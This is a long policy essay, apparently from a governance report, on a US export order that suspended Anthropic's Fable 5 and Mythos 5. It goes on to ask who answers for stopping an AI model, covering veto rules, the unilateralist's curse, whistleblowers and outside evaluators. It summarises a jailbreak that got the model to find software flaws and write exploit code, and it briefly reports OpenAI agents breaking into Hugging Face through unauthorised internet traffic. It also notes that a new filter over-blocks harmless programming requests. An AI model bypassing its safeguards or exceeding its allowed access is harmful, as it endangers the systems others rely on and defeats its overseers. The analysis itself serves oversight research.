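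CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order was not a general shutdown. The order did not require deletion either, and Anthropic kept the weights and left its older models in service. However, officials had asked by telephone for a complete withdrawal, and a licence rule about foreigners led to one.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule normally needs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

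Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

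The main legal doubt is whether someone who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a customer of Fable 5 never receives the weights. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

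Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from the department, that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology because a foreign company might ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the form a computer runs) is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein found the department's authority plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves be information needed for a cyberattack. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

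### Evidence

The government's account of events comes mainly from unnamed officials and David Sacks. Anthropic gave its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and people close to the company added details. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports both sides.

| Question | Government officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
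|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It could make a cyberweapon usable | It was narrow, and other public models could find the same flaws |
| What evidence was there? | The National Security Agency had checked Amazon's findings, which amounted to "proof" | Officials gave only a spoken account |
| Could Anthropic have avoided the order? | Yes, officials begged it for hours to cooperate | No, officials simply announced a 90-minute deadline |
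| Why did Anthropic not withdraw the model itself? | It put its product before safety | No developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a narrow one should not force a recall |

Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said that Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's statement on the day of the order had mentioned only that the model found flaws. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write the code, including a Chinese model and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

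These tests are good evidence that Amazon's particular results would have given an attacker little help. They are weaker evidence about what the same technique might have achieved on a harder target, since the model behind Fable 5's filters was much stronger than the eight others. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, argued in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

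The government could have answered these criticisms with a technical summary, but does not appear to have published one. Fortune cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

Officials may also have had reasons largely unrelated to Amazon's report. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. If that was the real worry, a narrower order about who could use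 Mythos would have dealt with it and left Fable 5 in service.

### Amazon's several roles

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which also trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips. An investor normally doesn't want a company's best product withdrawn, so Amazon's warning was more credible than the same warning from a competitor would have been. But Amazon also sells cloud services to the government and had early access to Mythos, so it had other interests to protect. Nobody has shown that these interests affected what it reported.

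Accounts of Amazon's motives differ. Herrera and Nolan's sources describe Jassy's remark as almost accidental, but someone familiar with the discussions told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models, so Amazon's warning does not by itself explain why the order covered only Anthropic. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Without their names, outsiders cannot tell whether any were competitors.

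A government should accept warnings from interested parties because they often know the most. It can reduce the risk of manipulation by repeating the test itself and recording who complained. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, does that kind of assessment. Less than a day passed between Jassy's call and the demand to withdraw the models, which left CAISI little time to test anything new.

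### Speed

The best argument for acting on incomplete evidence is that a government can restore a model later but cannot undo a break-in that happens while it waits. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, attackers could have used it over the weekend while experts argued. Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, and White House officials had heard Amodei compare the technology to a nuclear bomb. The officials were baffled that he would not take the model down while someone investigated. Customers could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8, and most had used Fable 5 for only three days.

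This argument is much stronger for the first days than for the whole period. Suppose the withdrawal cost Anthropic and its customers $50 million a day, and a serious attack would cost $10 billion (both figures are invented). A one-day stop would be worth it if it lowered the chance of an attack by more than 0.5 percentage points. An 18-day stop would have to lower it by more than 9 points. Officials should therefore require stronger evidence to continue a stop than to start one, and they have more time to collect it.

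The calculation also has to include attacks that the model would have helped to prevent. Stamos organised an open letter asking officials to reverse the order, partly because defenders needed the models to repair their networks. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. In Axios's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, made a similar complaint in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, arguing that defenders have to obey such an order while attackers do not.

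In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, gives figures that partly support them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which are maintained by volunteers and small teams and whose software anyone may use. The projects had repaired only 97. If the shortage is of people to make repairs, going 18 days without a tool that finds more flaws does less harm than the number of discoveries suggests. The loss does more harm to a large company with engineers ready to act on what the tool finds.

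### Notice and reasons

Lutnick's letter cited laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. It could hardly fix a fault quickly if officials would not describe it, although the company had some information because Amazon had reported its discovery to Anthropic before the order.

There is a good reason for secrecy here, because attackers could use a published jailbreak. But officials could have given the details to Anthropic privately and told the public what kind of danger they had found, who had tested it and what would end the restriction. Italy's data protection authority was more open when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT in March 2023. It published its reasons, and within two weeks it published the changes it required. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and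 restored it about four weeks after the order. Because the Italian case concerned privacy, officials could publish their reasons without helping an attacker.

Four members of the House, two from each party, put 12 questions to Lutnick on 18 June in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, what would make it reverse the order and who would decide. They also asked whether it had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later told Congress that no other department had reviewed the order and none had needed to. The Defense, Energy and State departments review applications for export licences, but the bureau does not have to consult them before it sends an "is informed" letter.

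### Equal treatment

Officials did not restrict GPT-5.5 or any other model already on the market. One told Axios this was because no other model exceeded the level Mythos had set. That distinction is reasonable if the concern is the abilities that the filters block, since breaking a stronger model's filters could release stronger abilities. But weaker models could also produce what Amazon's researchers actually obtained, so the distinction is a poor one if that is the concern.

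The gap between the models was also uncertain. Krikorian cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model was better. An export order could not remove open-weight Chinese models either, and Krikorian says two of these came out around the time of the order.

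Some critics suspected a political motive for the export order, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and the two were still in court. Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that it was connected to the earlier dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether he was seeing a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security.

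The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation. On 26 June, at officials' request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was not "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

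OpenAI still had an easier time than Anthropic. Officials approached it before the general release, so no customer lost a tool, and it could plan the launch around their request. They didn't order OpenAI to comply, but a company that had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models might not have felt free to refuse. OpenAI also had no published standard with which to dispute the restriction, so the government's decisions were no easier to check than before.

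### Appeal

Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but it chose to try to persuade officials instead. Its technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. The company could also have sued, but a court might have taken months, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from much of the ordinary law on judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

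One customer, an American legal technology company called Legion LegalTech with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). So no court has decided whether the order was lawful, and the government could use the same tool again. A short, reversible stop does less harm than a long one, but it is also likely to end before a judge can review it.

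### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for a list of approved American organisations, including their foreign staff. The list covered over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

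Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own account, stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic might notice the repeated attempts, though, and it says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure covers only this one technique. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

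CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of safeguards that officials had considered too weak to leave in service. This does not prove the order was a mistake, because strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. CAISI's own findings would be better evidence than a summary from the company whose safeguards it tested.

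Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if it failed to do so or if circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research. Several of these promises have little to do with the jailbreak, but an agency that can make a company's main product unavailable can obtain concessions that no law requires.

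The repair did not closely match the legal grounds for the order either. Lutnick had restricted foreigners' access because of the risk from foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic did not have to check users' nationality before foreigners could use Fable 5 again. Better filters do reduce what a hostile user of any nationality can obtain. The mismatch suggests that the government wanted a safety repair all along and used export law because it had no law for that purpose.

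### Who should have decided

Not all experts who disliked the order wanted the decision returned to Anthropic. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told Axios that the referee should be separate from the players, and that government should have the authority even though its abilities are currently limited. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, called the government's approach "very ad hoc". He added that people are only as safe as the least safe model on the market, which is a reason to apply one standard to every developer.

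Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted neither industry nor government to have full control. She proposed a government agency with enough technical skill to examine how companies build and test their models, along with outside audits and legal liability. She also objected to reviewing models mainly at public release, because companies press for quick approval and an unreleased model can still leak or be misused. Officials could instead assess each company's most capable models every three months. If such an agency had already known Fable 5 well, it could have judged Amazon's report faster and relied less on either company.

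Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make developers less open with the government. A company that expects a 90-minute ultimatum has a reason not to report faults that officials need to know about.

Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off without warning. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call". Lawfare reports that Sakana, a Japanese developer, afterwards advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls, and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to consider open-weight models. If many customers follow that advice, the government's use of its power over one model will have moved users to models that nobody can withdraw.

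### Procedures since June

In mid-July, the closest thing to a formal procedure was the voluntary scheme in President Trump's executive order of 2 June, issued ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on trusted early users. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that agencies had until August to create standard tests of the security risks. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, so the scheme is voluntary mainly in name.

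Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first two. The scale could give officials a stated threshold for acting, which they lacked in June. But the companies would be writing the standard for judging their own products, and the scale would not establish who may order a stop or how a developer can contest it.

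## Who answers for the decision

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order against Fable 5, so there is no doubt about who made that decision. But his letter did not say why the order was necessary, and if it was a mistake, he will almost certainly never have to pay for it. People use the word "responsibility" for at least four different things:

- The power to decide means that a person can halt training, withdraw a model or let it run.
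- The duty to act means that a person who learns of a danger has to do something about it, and is at fault for doing nothing.
- The duty to explain means that a person has to give reasons to someone who can question them.
- Liability means that a person or company has to pay compensation, or face punishment, for harm.

Problems arise when duty, power and liability fall to different people. A safety team may have a duty to report every danger it finds but no power to stop anything. A company may pay for an accident years after the managers who took the risk have left.

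In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The same problem can arise when a company releases an AI model. Suppose a new model helps someone make a pathogen. One team had removed most papers on dangerous viruses from the training data but missed a few. Another trained the model to persist with difficult tasks, without thinking about biology. The testers ran out of time and reported that they had found nothing serious so far. The engineers who built the filters relied on that report, a committee read a summary and recommended release, and the chief executive agreed.

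If six groups each do a defensible job but leave an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious fault, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent. Yet no group has reported a risk above 2 per cent.

Something similar happened at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026, but that nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic had milder incidents, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei blamed them partly on imperfect filtering of faulty training environments. A chief executive probably never hears about most decisions of that kind.

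### The argument of *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people are gradually giving away control of AI by delegating to it in organisations where nobody can refuse. They define control as the ability of identifiable people or institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. Those people or institutions must also answer for failing to use this ability. By this definition, someone who can only warn, audit or publish does not have control. The definition assumes that a model can be switched off, which is a separate, technical problem.

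They want every developer, investor, regulator and user of frontier models to answer three questions in public:

- Who in the organisation can refuse, and who answers for a decision to go ahead?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

A good answer names a person, gives the date the arrangement took effect and includes a number that someone else could measure. It also describes a stop that the organisation has used or has tested in front of independent observers, or admits that the organisation has done neither. The most informative number, in their view, is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A high number of stops could mean either that the overseers are alert or that the earlier work was bad.

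By this standard, the developers' current answers are incomplete. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it does not appear to have published who made the decision or who argued against it. Anthropic's policy identifies the two officers who decide, but does not include how often a challenge has changed their minds.

The paper proposes a written record of each important decision, completed before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be reversed. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary without the objectors' names. The supervisor could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents work outside a closed test environment.

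Developers would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Checking doesn't have to be quicker than building. The danger is "review debt", the paper's term for a company starting on its next model before it has dealt with the problems reviewers found in the last one.

One company could publish its arrangements next week without slowing down or needing anyone's agreement. A contract would come later and give the outside supervisor the power to order a stop. That power would take effect only when a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not be penalised. A law would come last and bind those who refused, because a company can leave a contract when a stop would mean losing years of work.

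This is a sensible order, but the first step is easy because it changes little. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if companies had to keep such records. The researchers support their case with fifty older practices, from football refereeing to bank supervision, and concede that these are analogies rather than evidence that the same methods would work for AI.

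### Scapegoats and unread records

A company could name a junior safety officer as the owner of a decision, ignore her advice and dismiss her after an accident. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the owner to be senior, recording what everyone else contributed, and judging the owner on how they decided, not on the outcome. Judging the decision this way is hard after a disaster, because the warning that came true looks obvious and investigators forget the many others that did not.

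The officer may also protect herself by refusing every release. The paper compares her to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. One remedy would be to require anyone who refuses a release to record their reasons too, including what the public would lose.

Records can also be useless. Staff may add an objection after the decision, too late to affect it, or file it where nobody reads it. Even a supervisor with real power might not use that power. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many measures, but it never used its strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

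The order against Fable 5 came with a name, a date and a stop that officials had actually used, but outsiders still could not judge it because the government withheld its evidence. Explanations can also be wrong, so they are worth much more when the people who receive them can check them. Nathan Calvin, in a list of complaints that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, says Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that claim.

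Companies have a legal reason to write less down, because if a manager rejects a written warning, a victim's lawyer can use the rejection as evidence. Voluntary records are therefore likely to be least complete for the most dangerous decisions, which is a good argument for moving fairly quickly from voluntary publication to legal requirements.

### How many people should be able to stop a model

If one person's refusal is enough to stop a model, the number of people who can refuse strongly affects the risk of error. Suppose five independent overseers each stop a safe model 10 per cent of the time and miss a dangerous one 30 per cent of the time. If any one of them can stop a model, a safe model survives only if all five approve it, so the chance of a false stop is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A dangerous model gets through only if all five miss it, and the chance of that is 0.3⁵, or 0.2 per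 cent. If at least three must agree to stop a model, false stops fall to 0.9 per cent but misses rise to 16 per cent.

| Overseers who must agree to a stop | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.2% |
| Two | 8% | 3% |
| Three | 0.9% | 16% |
| All five | 0.001% | 83% |

The best rule depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If one model in 100 is dangerous, and missing it does 100 times as much damage as stopping a safe one, then requiring two overseers to agree leads to the least damage on average, about a quarter as much as letting any one of them stop the model. But if stopping the model only means pausing it for a day, a miss might do 10,000 times as much damage as a false stop, and letting any one overseer act alone becomes the best rule. A company could therefore let one person pause a model but require several to agree before anyone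 deletes it or abandons it for good.

These figures assume that the overseers make mistakes independently, but they may all read the same test report from the developer. Suppose the report omits the danger in 20 per cent of cases, and all five overseers then miss it. In the other cases, each overseer misses it 12.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each still misses 30 per cent of dangerous models overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). But if any one overseer can stop a model, the group now misses 20 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. If three must agree to stop it, the group misses 21 per cent.

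A sixth overseer could help a lot if she ran her own tests, but would hardly help if she only read the same report as the others. Overseers are also likely to make the same mistakes if they work for the same employer or ask the same AI model to summarise the evidence. They can still benefit from discussion if each writes down a judgment before hearing the others.

### The unilateralist's curse

The 41 per cent chance of a false stop is an example of the unilateralist's curse, the same problem that can lead one of several careful companies to release a dangerous model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) assumes that each person's estimate of an action's value is correct on average but has random errors, so whoever overestimates the value most is the one who acts. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016)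 starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner often overpays because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

If the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. With five people, the chance that at least one acts is 58 per cent.

The same mathematics applies when any one person can block something good, so five overseers who can each veto a company's model will tend to stop it too often. A careful company's overseers may then hold back its model while a competitor releases a similar one.

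Bostrom and colleagues think the unilateralist's curse is worse for actions that nobody can undo. Their argument therefore applies most strongly to publishing a dangerous model's weights, because one company can do that alone, nobody can recall the copies, and everyone bears the risk. Deleting weights is also permanent, but it normally affects only the holder's own model. A competitor may have a similar one, and the developer can retrain its model at great expense.

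The risk that one person will destroy a model alone becomes the greater worry if a company holds the only model of its kind and defenders rely on it. If five employees could each erase every copy, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance of losing the model would again be 41 per cent. It is much safer to let one person withdraw a model if its weights are kept.

One remedy is to share evidence before anyone acts. Another is for each person to assume that he is the most optimistic of the group and act only on a higher estimate of the action's value. In one version of the model, someone deciding alone should act if the estimate is above zero, but each of four people should wait for an estimate above 1. The group could also make a single decision by following the law, taking a majority vote or even letting the tallest member decide.

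American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend some genetic engineering until a conference at Asilomar in California could settle safety rules. AI companies may need an exemption from antitrust law to do the same. Infobae reports that Amodei thinks competitors could not discuss limits on the pace of development without one from the American government.

The main objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. They reply that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a wider group,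 including the public, might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. The second point supports an employee who reveals a danger more than one who copies the weights, since the public would probably want to know about the danger but would not want the weights to spread.

A discussion of *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, which its author does not present as a rebuttal, centers on whether people learn from what others do. A company that sees four rivals holding back similar models should become less confident that its own is safe. But the rivals may be waiting for more computers, in which case their delay is not evidence about safety.

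### Companies, directors and officials

The table shows roughly how American law and company rules divide the four kinds of responsibility today.

| Who | Can they stop a model? | Must they act on a danger? | To whom must they explain? | Who can make them pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, as a company | Yes | Must take reasonable care | State officials, on some risks | Victims, if they can prove their case |
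| Directors | Yes, through the managers | Must watch for major risks and not ignore warnings | Shareholders | Shareholders, on the company's behalf, for bad faith |
| Federal officials | Sometimes | Usually a matter of discretion | Congress; a court if someone sues | Almost nobody |
| Employees | Only if the company lets them | As their job requires | Their managers | Rarely anyone |
| Outside evaluators | No | As their contract requires | The company and, in some cases, the public | Depends on their contract |

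A victim who sues a developer for negligence has to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. If a criminal used the model, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm, or that he could have found the same information elsewhere. The first argument is weaker if the developer had predicted such a crime from its own tests.

Product liability claims can be easier for victims to win because they may only have to show that the product was defective, not that its maker was careless. American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, go ahead in a case over a teenager's suicide, without deciding whether the company was liable.

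A revised European directive settles the point for software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but not a business's losses when its supplier suddenly withdraws a model. Compensation for those losses depends on the contract, which usually limits what the supplier owes.

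Directors rarely pay personally for a bad decision. Delaware courts will not normally punish a board that considered the evidence honestly and reached the wrong decision. But they may hold directors liable if the board made no attempt to monitor a vital risk or knowingly ignored warnings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety before contaminated products killed three people.

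Boeing's shareholders brought a similar case over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. It settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing rather than to the victims' families. These cases give an AI company's board a good reason to read its safety reports, but a weaker reason to reject them.

Officials answer mainly to politicians. Federal law generally protects them from personal lawsuits over their official work, and it protects the government from claims about policy judgments. A court may cancel an unlawful order, but it would rarely compensate the company for lost sales. An official who fails to order a stop is even safer, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

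Congress can still hold hearings after a disaster, but officials could reply that the law did not let them act. Calvin says the bill Anthropic wrote would set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model, which would make that excuse more plausible.

### Staff who raise alarms

Employees may be the first to see that a company is ignoring a danger, but the law protects them better for reporting it than for stopping it. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks at frontier developers. Their employer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

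An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job may not qualify. She could still rely on California's general protection for people who report illegal acts, but many dangerous decisions are legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

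Because Anthropic is publicly listed, federal law forbids it to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud, which could include lying to investors about a model's safety. Another federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. Neither law gives employees a general right to take their concerns to a newspaper.

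Private agreements can discourage criticism too. In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the terms. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives". Having left, he could say this freely, but he could no longer see what the company was doing.

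Other dangerous industries go further by letting workers halt operations themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the cord that any worker at Toyota can pull to halt the production line, and federal rules that give workers on American offshore platforms the authority to stop dangerous work. An AI company could similarly let any engineer pause a training run for a few hours while someone senior investigated. A company with thousands of employees would have many false alarms, so this would work only if each pause were short and cheap. No American law appears to require companies to give engineers this authority. An engineer who paused a run without permission could lose her job even if she turned out to be right.

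### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying they could check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

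CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had offices, computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They could not see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

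Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. A few days before the company announced these terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak.

OpenAI's known arrangements are more limited. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. Testers can find faults in that time, but they cannot tell whether the company keeps its promises for the rest of the year.

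None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of the sample size and how the questions were asked. A bank supervisor with a similar finding could order changes, but METR could only publish its review. However, a critical review does not always justify a stop. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August report that autumn, and according to Mowshowitz's summary, it criticized the methods but agreed that the risk was low.

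A public warning from METR can still have some effect, because directors who ignore it are in a weaker legal position than directors who never received one, and a regulator or customer may act on it. But the companies choose who evaluates them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had worked with the company before, but had no right to insist on testing the model.

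Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out what makes those supervisors effective. Banks do not decide whether supervisors get paid, and supervisors can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a common fund that every participating developer contributes to. This would make it harder for one company to punish a critic, but Newman and colleagues doubt that bodies funded almost entirely by the leading developers are independent.

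A contract could let evaluators order a short emergency stop. Only an independent body could extend the stop, and the company would get a quick appeal. The contract would also have to protect evaluators from being sued over an honest mistake, or they might never dare to use this power. METR, one such evaluator, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and one wrongly delayed release could cost Anthropic far more than that.
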